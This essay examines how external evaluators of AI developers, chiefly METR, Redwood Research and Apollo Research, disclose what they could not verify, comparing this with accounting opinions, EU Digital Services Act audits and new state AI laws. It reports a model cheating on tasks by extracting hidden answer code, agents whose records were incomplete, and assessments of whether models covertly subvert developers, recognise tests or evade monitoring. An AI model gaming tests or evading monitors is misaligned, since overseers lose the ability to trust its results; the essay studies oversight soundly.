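METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how staff used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small ones but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

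No company had made this claim for METR to check, so the nearest equivalent is a direct examination with an unmodified conclusion. METR opened with a new element, a redaction summary statement, in which it wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". If a company had insisted on hiding something important, METR could have issued a "qualified" statement instead.

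As with the accountants' formulas, readers can notice when the standard wording of the redaction statement changes, so METR can warn them without revealing what it couldn't publish. But the statement covers only information that METR saw. A company could give METR very little, redact none of it, and still receive a clean statement, so the statement can't replace a description of METR's access.

METR also decided what counted as important. It called this a subjective judgement and said that companies had removed several interesting details supporting its main claims, but that it had not issued a qualified statement as a result. It also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor especially relevant. METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

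The companies could not veto the report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor changes for accuracy or to add information. But METR had agreed in advance that a company could leave the project silently, for any reason, until it approved any of its non-public information for publication. Readers therefore can't tell from the report whether another company joined and then withdrew, and they might never learn of a failed assessment.

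The option to leave may have been necessary to get four competitors to join a pilot. It would be much harder to justify in a regular audit, because the companies with the worst results would have the strongest reason to use it.

### Three estimates and no robust measurement

METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June is the clearest example of an evaluator declining to stand behind its own measurement. METR usually estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. METR (2026) gave three estimates:

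| How METR treated cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement of the model's abilities. Publishing only the first, which followed METR's standard method and looked fairly precise, would have hidden that a different but defensible choice raised the figure at least 24-fold. A single range of 11 to 270 hours would also have misled readers by suggesting uncertainty about one quantity, when each estimate is of a slightly different quantity.

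Greater access to OpenAI might not have helped with this part, because METR already had the model, a version without its usual safeguards, and the raw reasoning. The main obstacle was the state of the science, and METR made that clear by explaining how cheating affected each figure.

METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. So METR effectively disclaimed an opinion on the measurement but gave a favourable conclusion on the risk. An accountant could do the same with enough other evidence. But some of METR's other evidence came from OpenAI, and the long-term trend is a weak guide to this model because the three estimates can't show whether the model departed from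 it.

METR also said that ordinary tests before release could not determine whether training was teaching models to evade monitoring, and that finding out would require deep access to a company's internal systems. Naming the missing access is more useful than a general warning about uncertainty, because a regulator or insurer can ask for that access next time.

OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and said it changed no conclusions or tone as a result. It still told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. That was the right advice, because readers cannot see any reports that a company blocked.

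### What OpenAI "attested" about Hugging Face

In the investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August, the researchers answered the seven agreed questions but gave no overall opinion on OpenAI's safety. This resembles an agreed-upon procedures engagement, although the researchers interpreted their findings more freely than an accountant would. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists what the researchers did not examine, including earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. They had not seen OpenAI's separate report before publication and did not confirm its claims.

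The researchers worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that AI agents had posted, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They disclosed that a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

When the researchers had to rely on OpenAI for a claim, they often said so in the same sentence. For instance, the agents had begun using an internal system to communicate before the period for which the researchers had good records, and the researchers saw only one transcript from that earlier time. They wrote that OpenAI "attested" that they were not missing any critical steps in the interim, and that switching to a fresh copy of the system had erased the earlier messages.

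This wording takes almost no extra effort and prevents a common mistake. If the researchers had written "the messages were erased", readers would assume that someone outside OpenAI had checked. It works best when evaluators use it consistently, because readers will otherwise assume that the evaluator confirmed every unmarked statement.

The researchers also marked material that OpenAI had not let them print. Their private report quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public one to 30. They paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets to distinguish them from direct quotes. Footnotes record where OpenAI removed numbers. Redwood Research's edition of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), also states at the top that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the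 conclusions.

Evaluators sometimes closed a gap by reporting it to the developer before publication, as can happen when accountants show a board their planned wording. The researchers originally had two days on site. When they questioned how OpenAI had compiled the data, OpenAI invited them back. After they noted in a second draft that the records were incomplete, OpenAI invited them again and provided a fuller set of records.

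METR said OpenAI's feedback also led it to change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and to correct errors. In June it had said that OpenAI's review changed neither the report's conclusions nor its tone. METR stood by its substantive claims in August, but readers should probably put less weight on how serious the report makes the incident sound than on its specific findings.

### A 61-page report that the public can't read

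METR and Redwood Research ran another pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, this time to assess its system for monitoring AI agents. They published a summary on 22 October. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story, reports that each organisation sent one researcher. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and its devices never left the building.

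OpenAI received a 61-page report. The evaluators, METR and Redwood, had agreed to give the public only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* says that, according to METR, OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions, unlike in some earlier evaluations.

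Readers therefore got less information than they did in August, even though the researchers had deep access. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR could tell readers whether the missing material was important. In this case, readers know that OpenAI had a fuller account but can't judge how it differs from the public one. The evaluators called for more transparency in future.

OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the problems affecting its production safeguards. The summary reported this and rightly added that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. An unverified fix is still a company claim, however credible the people who found the problem. Without the caveat, readers might have thought that METR and Redwood had confirmed the fixes as well as the problems.

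The public summary most resembles findings without a conclusion. It is less informative than a report on agreed-upon procedures, because readers don't get a complete list of what the evaluators did and found.

### What Apollo can publish about OpenAI

The agreement that OpenAI announced with Apollo Research in November goes further in setting out how to report missing evidence. Six Apollo researchers are to work at OpenAI for four months and assess four claims about subversion, which roughly means a model covertly working against its developers:

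| Claim | What could stop Apollo from confirming it |
|---|---|
| Training did not give models an incentive for subversion | OpenAI might show Apollo only some of the training |
| Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it | Models might recognise the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Records of internal use might be incomplete |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Nobody knows what undetected reasoning would look like |

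If Apollo can't tell whether subversive reasoning would be detectable, the detection rate could be close to zero. Finding no such reasoning in the records of internal use would then set no useful limit on the number of violations, however many records Apollo checks. Apollo should therefore avoid reporting a favourable verdict on internal use separately from its verdict on detectability.

Apollo plans two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, each report will include its methods, conclusions and limitations, and any questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and what readers can no longer judge for themselves.

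The agreement also bars Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

METR had used interviews at Anthropic to test the company's statements. Apollo's rule partly reverses this, because OpenAI has to approve what an employee told Apollo before Apollo can publish it as evidence. The rule is reasonable in that one engineer may be mistaken about what other teams do, but it gives OpenAI some control over evidence that contradicts the company. The rule is tolerable because Apollo can report a refusal, and readers can learn something from that, as they can when a company won't sign the written representations in ISA 580.

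OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical or security reasons, or to protect intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI chooses which employees may speak to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest people. A statement such as "no employee contradicted the company" would therefore need a note about who chose the employees.

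The other assessors have different terms. Mowshowitz reports that Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. ITPro reports that Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR's first assessment covers one training run, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR had proposed something broader.

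Publication terms also differ at Anthropic, where SecureBio needs approval to publish and METR doesn't. Readers can therefore infer little from the name "embedded evaluator" about what will be made public. A report should state the evaluator's publication terms as well as its access.

### The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, publicly accused OpenAI of not providing the access it had promised, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch. He wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the entire scope of the evaluation as part of the training of one model. Outside experts told TechCrunch that this would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act as their developers intend.

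Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. Chen said evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. OpenAI did not say which part of Meinke's statement it considered inaccurate.

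Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, agreed with Apollo on the substance. In a memo, it said the access was insufficient for what Apollo has to assess and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

Both companies' accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may intend to widen access in stages, while Apollo may reasonably fear that it will run out of time before the later stages begin. Infobae notes that neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. If OpenAI refused Apollo's request for records within the agreed scope, Apollo's eventual report should treat the refusal as a scope limitation imposed by the company. If the agreement never included those records, the parties narrowed the claim at the start, and Apollo should say that the published claim is broader than the one it could examine.

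Even if access stays narrow, Apollo wouldn't necessarily have to issue a disclaimer on all four claims. It could probably reach a conclusion about the training it had examined. But a single run contains no direct evidence of what models did across months of internal use, so without other records Apollo would have to write "could not be assessed" beside that claim. Tests on one model also wouldn't show how others behave.

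Apollo could settle much of the factual dispute by publishing a list of its requests, the date of each, and OpenAI's answers. The agreement requires both sides to keep a record of formal conversations, so the material for such a list should exist. As of 5 December, the talks were continuing and nobody had announced a date for Apollo's final report.

### The reports side by side

The last column gives the nearest equivalent in accounting, since none of these evaluators used an accountant's standard opinion.

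| Report | What the evaluators lacked | What they told readers | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Facts about the model that only OpenAI knew | OpenAI's checklist answers increased their confidence | Unmodified opinion that relies partly on written representations |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | A way to verify Anthropic's effective compute estimates | They could not directly verify the estimates | Unmodified opinion with separate verdicts |
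| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Confidence that the alignment tests caught everything | They agreed about the risk, but some supporting claims were weak | Unmodified opinion with reservations about the reasoning |
| Anthropic on automated research, May 2026 | Adequate evidence in Anthropic's report | They agreed about the risk, but not that the report established it | Unmodified on the risk, adverse on the argument |
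| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Permission to publish everything they saw | No unmentioned redaction was important to their conclusions | Direct examination with an unmodified conclusion |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | A reliable way to count cheating | Three estimates, none of them robust | Disclaimer on the measurement, favourable conclusion on the risk |
| Hugging Face, August 2026 | Some records, including nearly all from before 7 July | What OpenAI had "attested", and that no unmentioned redaction was important | Agreed-upon procedures |
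| OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | Verification of OpenAI's fixes | They had not verified the fixes | Findings without a conclusion |
| Apollo at OpenAI, pending | Possibly records beyond one training run | No report yet | Separate verdicts, possibly with one or more disclaimers |

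## What laws require when an auditor cannot verify something, and what has followed

AI developers have mostly chosen their evaluators and negotiated what those evaluators may publish, but large online platforms in the EU have less freedom. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires any platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it obeys the law. The DSA is about online services, not AI models, and covers matters such as how a platform handles reports of illegal content and what risks it poses to society. It requires auditors to explain what they could not audit, and platforms have published two full rounds of reports under it.

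### Three opinions and a duty to explain

Article 37 of the DSA allows three audit opinions: positive, positive with comments, and negative. It has no fourth opinion for cases where the auditor could not reach a conclusion, but it does require an explanation. In the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, an auditor who was "unable to audit certain specific elements" or to express an opinion must include "an explanation of the circumstances and the reasons" in the report.

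The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). The auditor gives a separate conclusion on each obligation, with reasonable assurance, and then combines them into an overall opinion:

- It is positive if every conclusion is positive.
- It is positive with comments if at least one conclusion has comments and none is negative.
- It is negative if at least one conclusion is negative.

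"Positive with comments" isn't a qualified opinion. It means that the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks about its benchmarks or suggests improvements.

The regulation doesn't specify how obligations on which the auditor couldn't reach a conclusion should affect the overall opinion. Suppose she reaches a positive conclusion on 50 obligations, "positive with comments" on one, and no conclusion on ten. Read literally, the rule for combining conclusions makes the overall opinion "positive with comments", regardless of the ten. She must still explain why she couldn't reach the required assurance on the ten.

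The regulation is much stricter about access. Platforms must give auditors all the data they need "without undue delay", as well as access to staff, premises, test systems and subcontractors.

### Where auditors gave no conclusion

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists the gaps in the first audits of Facebook and TikTok. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) covers X's reports, as does *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) by BDO, the second auditor.

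| Platform and auditor | Published | Obligations with no conclusion | Auditor's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, EY | 2024 | 14 | The Commission was investigating them |
| TikTok, KPMG | 2024 | 6 | The Commission was investigating them |
| X, FTI Consulting | 2024 | At least 1 | FTI couldn't verify that X had kept the records behind its risk assessments |
| X, BDO | 2025 | 10 | The Commission was investigating them |

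These gaps were common. Nine of the 19 platforms in the first round received more than one disclaimer, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025). (KPMG audits some of the platforms itself.)

Auditors also responded differently to the same missing information. The DSA lets users take disputes to certified outside bodies, but the Commission had not yet published its list of them. Zalando's auditor disclaimed an opinion on the obligations this affected. Other auditors excluded similar obligations from their scope, or gave a positive conclusion because the platform had done what it could. A reader comparing Zalando with its competitors would think Zalando had a problem that the others didn't.

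Summary figures also tend to leave out the obligations on which auditors couldn't reach a conclusion. Meta (2024) reported that over 90% of the 54 Facebook obligations that received a conclusion were fully compliant, and then disclosed the 14 that received none. Ninety per cent of 54 is about 49, or 72% of all 68 obligations. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the second-round conclusions as 79% positive, 15% positive with comments and 6% negative. These figures add up to 100%, so they exclude the obligations without a conclusion, which KPMG shows elsewhere in the study.

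The overall opinions are even harder to interpret. In 2025, BDO gave X no negative conclusions and wrote that its overall opinion would have been "positive with comments" without the ten gaps. It instead called the opinion "'Negative' (Qualified)", explaining that it lacked enough evidence to form a conclusion. In accounting terms, this wording mixes an adverse opinion, a qualified opinion and a disclaimer. When Facebook and Instagram had the same problem that year, their auditor gave no overall opinion.

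One negative conclusion is enough to make the whole opinion negative, so 19 of the 23 services in the second round got a negative opinion. They included X, which had no negative conclusions, and Wikipedia, which had the highest share of them. Readers therefore learned very little from the overall opinion and had to go through the separate conclusions.

### Whether an investigation is a good reason to stop

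The auditors mainly argued that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. EY wrote that the investigations might "present potentially significant contrary evidence" about Facebook's compliance. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO, had advised that auditors should often withhold a conclusion in such cases.

Holznagel finds no basis for this in Article 37. The platforms hadn't refused access, and EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. If the evidence was sensitive, the platform could have redacted the published report. The Commission's own regulation also supports the opposite conclusion, because it treats outside signs of a problem as grounds for doubt and requires auditors to run tests when they have reasonable doubts. Holznagel thinks the opening of an investigation should count as such a sign.

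BDO complained that it didn't know what criteria the Commission was applying, which is a real difficulty because careful readers can disagree about what a new law requires. Albert suspects that auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. But auditors could have reported what their own evidence showed and warned that the Commission might have more. That would have been more useful than a disclaimer citing the investigations, which told readers nothing new because the investigations were already public.

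FTI gave negative conclusions on two of X's risk-assessment obligations even though the Commission was investigating them. In one case, X said it had assessed the risks from its use of data but did not produce the assessment. Normally, an auditor who doesn't receive a document has a scope limitation. But if the law requires the company to have done the assessment, failing to produce it can be evidence of a breach. A law can therefore reduce the number of disclaimers by specifying what companies must be able to show.

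FTI didn't take this approach in every case. X also had a duty to keep the documents behind its risk assessments, and FTI gave no conclusion on whether X had met that duty because it couldn't verify that the documents existed. An auditor could reasonably argue that a company that can't produce its records has failed in its duty to keep them.

### Limits outside the conclusions

Some of the largest limits on these audits don't appear in counts of missing conclusions. In its audit of YouTube, EY gave conclusions on how the platform handles risks, and those risks depend heavily on how it recommends videos. But in a general section on "inherent limitations", EY declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". According to Holznagel, KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements.

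EY gave no assurance on the system that creates much of the risk because, it said, algorithms may not always work as intended, but that is a reason to test them. A reader who went straight to the conclusions on risk could easily miss the lack of assurance. If an AI auditor wrote the same about a model, she would have little left to give assurance on.

EY's contract with Meta also left Meta to interpret the law. For example, the DSA requires platforms to handle some complaints in a "timely" way, which Facebook defined as within 72 hours. A positive conclusion may therefore mean only that a platform met its own definition. Holznagel wants auditors to interpret the law themselves and accepts that they would sometimes disagree, as courts do.

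### What the platforms and the Commission did next

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on its risk assessments. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on the obligations that FTI had found X was breaching. Only one other platform, AliExpress, changed auditors between the two rounds of audits.

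After X changed auditors, the new report had a gap where the previous one had found a breach. Someone who read only the 2025 report would not have learned of the problems the previous auditor found. X's experience suggests that the DSA doesn't require a new auditor to say whether such problems still exist. Companies can have good reasons to change auditors, and some EU rules for other audits require it.

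Meanwhile, the Commission continued its own investigations. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reported that TikTok and Meta appeared to be denying researchers adequate access to public data. The Commission also preliminarily found that Meta had not given users simple ways to report illegal content or an effective way to challenge moderation decisions. A year earlier, EY had given no conclusion on the corresponding obligations for Facebook, and KPMG had given none for TikTok.

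KPMG had also reached no conclusion on one of TikTok's advertising obligations. The Commission made preliminary findings against TikTok over advertising transparency in May 2025 and later accepted binding commitments with deadlines of two to 12 months, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. The Paypers' *EU finds Meta in breach of DSA over minor access failures* reports that the Commission also faulted Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency obligations.

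The auditors had often withheld a conclusion on the points where the Commission later found problems. These gaps didn't cause the findings, because the Commission was already investigating. Albert reports that by December 2025 the Commission had not formally said whether auditors may withhold a conclusion because of an ongoing investigation. Investigations are too slow to make up for the gaps in audits. KPMG counted 15 investigations by January 2026, of which the Commission had concluded three.

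### Repeated disclaimers at the Pentagon

Disclaimers have continued for much longer at the US Department of Defense. Its inspector general disclaimed an opinion on the department's accounts for every fiscal year from 2018, the first year of full audits, to 2025. The causes included incomplete property records and many accounting systems that did not work well together. Congress, which could hardly close the department, kept funding it, and the department's budget grew.

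The audits gave managers a list of weaknesses to fix, and the Marine Corps, one part of the department, earned a clean opinion on its own accounts for 2023. But the disclaimers on the whole department did not get the problems fixed quickly. A disclaimer puts much less pressure on an organisation that will get its money anyway than on a listed company, whose accounts the US securities regulator would reject.

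### What AI rules ask auditors to report

Illinois is the only US state whose AI law requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). Under its SB 315, large frontier developers must be audited every year from 2028 or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law and, if not, describe each deviation and recommend improvements.

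An auditor who lacks evidence has no obvious way to answer whether the developer complied. She doesn't know that it did, and if she writes that it didn't, she has no deviation to describe. She could still give a disclaimer, because the audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and accountants' standards include disclaimers. It would be safer for the law to allow disclaimers expressly, as the DSA does.

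In the debate on the bill, a representative of TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The objection is weaker if auditors can write "could not verify" instead of always answering yes or no, because they then don't have to guess.

According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, Illinois gives auditors a right to the materials they reasonably need, and their pay can't depend on the result. But the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report and sends that copy to the state within 30 days. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version, though the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. If the developer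 redacted the auditor's account of a missing log, the state, like the public, might not learn that the log was missing.

Illinois's decisions could matter elsewhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws in Illinois, California and New York together amount to a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. New York's RAISE Act doesn't require an outside audit, so it doesn't lead to a report in which an auditor could say what it was unable to verify.

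California's two new laws regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Audit reports there must state their scope, meaning what the auditor set out to examine, which may be more than she managed to see. AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from conducting AI audits, so the state could in principle remove one who hid the limits of her work. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for verification organisations, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Those groups could copy the DSA's duty to explain what the auditor couldn't check, and add a rule on how those gaps affect the overall opinion.

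The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it, NPR reports. In the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A company can therefore choose an evaluation, which need not verify any of its claims. Because the accord is voluntary, it gives auditors no legal right to evidence that a company withholds.

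### What a disclaimer could cost a developer

A duty to explain a gap doesn't by itself give a developer a reason to close it, but a law could attach consequences to a disclaimer. An auditor might issue a disclaimer if, for example, managers won't show her the logs she needs to verify that the developer monitored the internal use of its models.

The law could attach **no consequence** to a disclaimer and leave readers to react. This makes it easier for auditors to be honest, because a disclaimer does their client little harm. It also means the law doesn't punish developers for claims that nobody knows how to verify. But it works only if readers have some power over the developer. An insurer can refuse cover, but people who might be harmed by a model they never bought can't do much. The developer in the example could withhold the same logs every year without penalty from the law.

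The law could set a deadline for access, giving the developer, say, 30 days to hand over the logs, after which the auditor would update her report. This would be a small burden on an honest developer, and a developer that missed the deadline could no longer claim that it just needed more time. Deadlines would also help with the short notice that is common in AI evaluation. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. If the 30 days started only after the release, the evidence would come too late to affect it.

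A deadline doesn't help if the logs have been deleted or the science isn't advanced enough to verify the claim. It also needs a penalty, because otherwise the developer could miss it and receive the same disclaimer a month later.

A regulator could adopt a presumption against the developer, treating the monitoring as absent unless the developer proves otherwise. The main argument for this is that the developer has the evidence and the regulator doesn't. The main argument against it is that many developers with nothing to hide also refuse access. In the earlier example, companies withheld evidence for 80 false claims and 180 true ones, so a regulator who presumed all 260 false would be wrong about 69% of them.

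However, some companies would cooperate to avoid the presumption. If 150 of the 180 honest ones handed over their evidence, only 110 claims would remain unverified, and 80 of those, or 73%, would be false. The presumption would become more accurate because it gave honest companies a reason to cooperate. This works only if they can cooperate safely, for instance by showing a trade secret to the regulator in private. It also wouldn't work when evidence has been lost or depends on an unsolved scientific problem, because honest companies couldn't produce it.

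The DSA audits suggest another exception. EY and BDO attributed their gaps to the Commission's investigations, not to the platforms. If every gap were presumed to be a breach, a regulator could create a breach by opening an investigation that led the auditor to stop work.

The strictest option would be to forbid the developer from releasing a model until an auditor has verified the claim. This would give developers a very strong reason to keep logs and show them, and it would prevent harm that a later fine could only punish. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect many governments to want confidence that developers have tested a model properly before they allow its deployment.

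Barring release would be a poor remedy in the example, because the missing evidence concerns internal use, which could continue while the public waited. An annual audit is also badly timed, because a developer may release several models before the next one. If the law required an auditor to verify something that nobody yet can, such as the absence of every dangerous ability, the bar would last indefinitely. Some people may want that for the most capable models, but legislators should decide it openly instead of letting it depend on which opinion an auditor chooses.

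Barring release when an auditor cannot verify a claim makes most sense for a few claims that a developer can prove beforehand if it prepares, such as having run certain tests on the final version. It would be hard to defend for other claims.

A developer gains more from finding a lenient auditor when an unfavourable report has heavier consequences. X hired a new auditor even though an unfavourable report had few direct consequences, and a developer facing a blocked release would have far more reason to do so. Auditors would feel this pressure too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies already "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators, and that only legal mandates would change this. Such a mandate could require a new auditor to state whether the developer has resolved each problem or gap that the previous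 auditor reported.

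## How readers respond to qualified opinions and disclaimers

A disclaimer that carries no legal penalty affects the developer only if readers react to it. Researchers have studied these reactions at length only for company accounts, which lenders and investors read before deciding where to put their money.

Most of these studies are about auditors who doubted a company's future, perhaps because it faced a large lawsuit or might run out of cash. Those auditors may have seen every document they asked for. An auditor who can't get an AI developer's test logs is missing evidence, so the research is only an indirect guide to how people would read her report.

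### Loan officers and a tax claim

In the early 1980s, US auditors who faced an uncertainty such as a lawsuit could give a "subject to" opinion, approving the accounts subject to the lawsuit's outcome. Canada had abolished these opinions in 1980, on the grounds that auditors did not need to warn about an uncertainty that the company had already disclosed properly. Abdel-khalik, Graul and Newton (1984), in *Eliminating "Subject To" Audit Qualification, Contradictory Standards, and Assessment of Risk*, tested whether lenders learned anything from the opinion that they couldn't learn from the company's footnote.

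In one experiment, researchers met 64 Canadian loan officers one at a time and showed them the accounts of three hypothetical companies. Each officer set an interest rate for a four-year loan to each company, then revised it as two more years of accounts arrived. In the second year, one company disclosed in a footnote a tax claim about as large as the cash its operations had brought in that year. One group of officers saw this footnote with a "subject to" opinion, and the other saw it with a clean opinion. A control company had no claim against it.

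| What the officers saw in the second year | Average change in the interest rate premium |
|---|---|
| Tax claim in a footnote, "subject to" opinion | Up 0.07 percentage points |
| Tax claim in a footnote, clean opinion | Down 0.01 |
| No claim, clean opinion (control) | Down 0.08 in one group and 0.10 in the other |

Loan officers cut the control company's interest rate, presumably because its loan was a year closer to repayment. The other company lost most of that cut because of the tax claim, even when the auditor gave no warning. The warning added about 0.08 percentage points, or $7,600 a year on a loan of $10 million, but the difference was not statistically significant. Abdel-khalik and colleagues concluded that lenders respond mainly to the disclosed problem and not to the auditor's opinion about it.

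The results don't rule out a sizeable effect, though. With only about 30 officers in each group, they are consistent with anything from a cut of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.19. The footnote alone made a difference of about 0.09 points, so the opinion's effect could have been twice as large.

The officers didn't think the opinion mattered much. When the researchers asked them to divide 100 points among six factors, they gave it about 9, compared with 12 for footnotes and 43 for profit history and cash flow together. But they worked in a country that had already dropped these opinions, and many said they had adapted by analysing the accounts more thoroughly or asking managers for more information. Lenders who still relied on the warning might have reacted more strongly. According to Abdel-khalik and colleagues, Libby had also found no effect in a 1979 mail experiment with 36 bankers, though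 critics questioned its design.

### When the auditor repeats or withholds

A later experiment reached the opposite conclusion. Bamber and Stratton (1997) tested how 77 loan officers responded to a newer US format, in which the auditor describes the uncertainty in an extra paragraph. Although the company had already disclosed the same uncertainty, the paragraph affected the officers' risk assessments, the interest premium, and whether they granted the loan.

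Bamber and Stratton also found some evidence that the paragraph influenced officers as an independent second opinion, rather than by pointing them to a footnote they would otherwise have skimmed. If so, an auditor can influence readers even when she tells them nothing new, because they trust her more than they trust the company.

The two experiments used different formats and different groups of lenders, and either difference could explain why their results conflict. The Canadian result is also too imprecise to be strong evidence against the later one. Neither experiment shows how lenders would respond if the auditor could not form an opinion.

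LaSalle and Anandarajan (1997), in *Bank loan officers' reactions to audit reports issued to entities with litigation*, came closer to that question. Some of their loan officers read a disclaimer, and others read an unqualified report with a paragraph explaining the same uncertainty. The effect depended on whether the company faced a lawsuit or might not survive:

| Effect of a disclaimer, compared with a paragraph | Lawsuit | Doubts about survival |
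|---|---|---|
| Less willing to grant a line of credit | Yes | Yes |
| Lower assessment of the company's ability to service its debt | Yes | Yes |
| Lower assessed chance of higher profits | Yes | No significant difference |
| Higher interest rate if the loan went ahead | Yes | No significant difference |

The disclaimer may have added less when the company's survival was in doubt because a paragraph about possible bankruptcy is already alarming. In either case, lenders treated "we do not express an opinion" as bad news about the company, not just as a lack of information.

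But these disclaimers were about an uncertain future. The officers might have been more suspicious of a company that had refused to show its auditor a file. The experiment also didn't compare a disclaimer with a qualified or adverse opinion, so it doesn't show whether lenders see a disclaimer as milder than an adverse opinion.

These officers were all deciding on hypothetical loans, with no money at stake. Chen, He and colleagues studied loan spreads and other lending terms. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2018), the wording auditors use to support an opinion contains useful information that can affect a company's finances. Lenders may therefore respond to the reason for an opinion as well as its type, which is encouraging for AI auditors who explain why they couldn't see the logs.

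Earlier findings on how lenders respond to doubts about a company's survival are "very mixed", according to Jarvinen, Myllymaki and colleagues, who used eye tracking to study how loan officers read audit reports.

### Share prices after an audit report

Researchers measure investors' reaction to an audit opinion by comparing the company's share price around the day the audit report comes out with the price they would have expected without it. If a share falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is about −2%.

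Menon and Williams (2010), in *Investor Reaction to Going Concern Audit Reports*, studied going-concern reports, in which the auditor doubts that the company can stay in business. They used a much larger sample than earlier studies and found that share prices fell when a report came out. Prices fell more if the auditor mentioned trouble obtaining finance, so investors seem to have read the auditor's reasons as well as the opinion.

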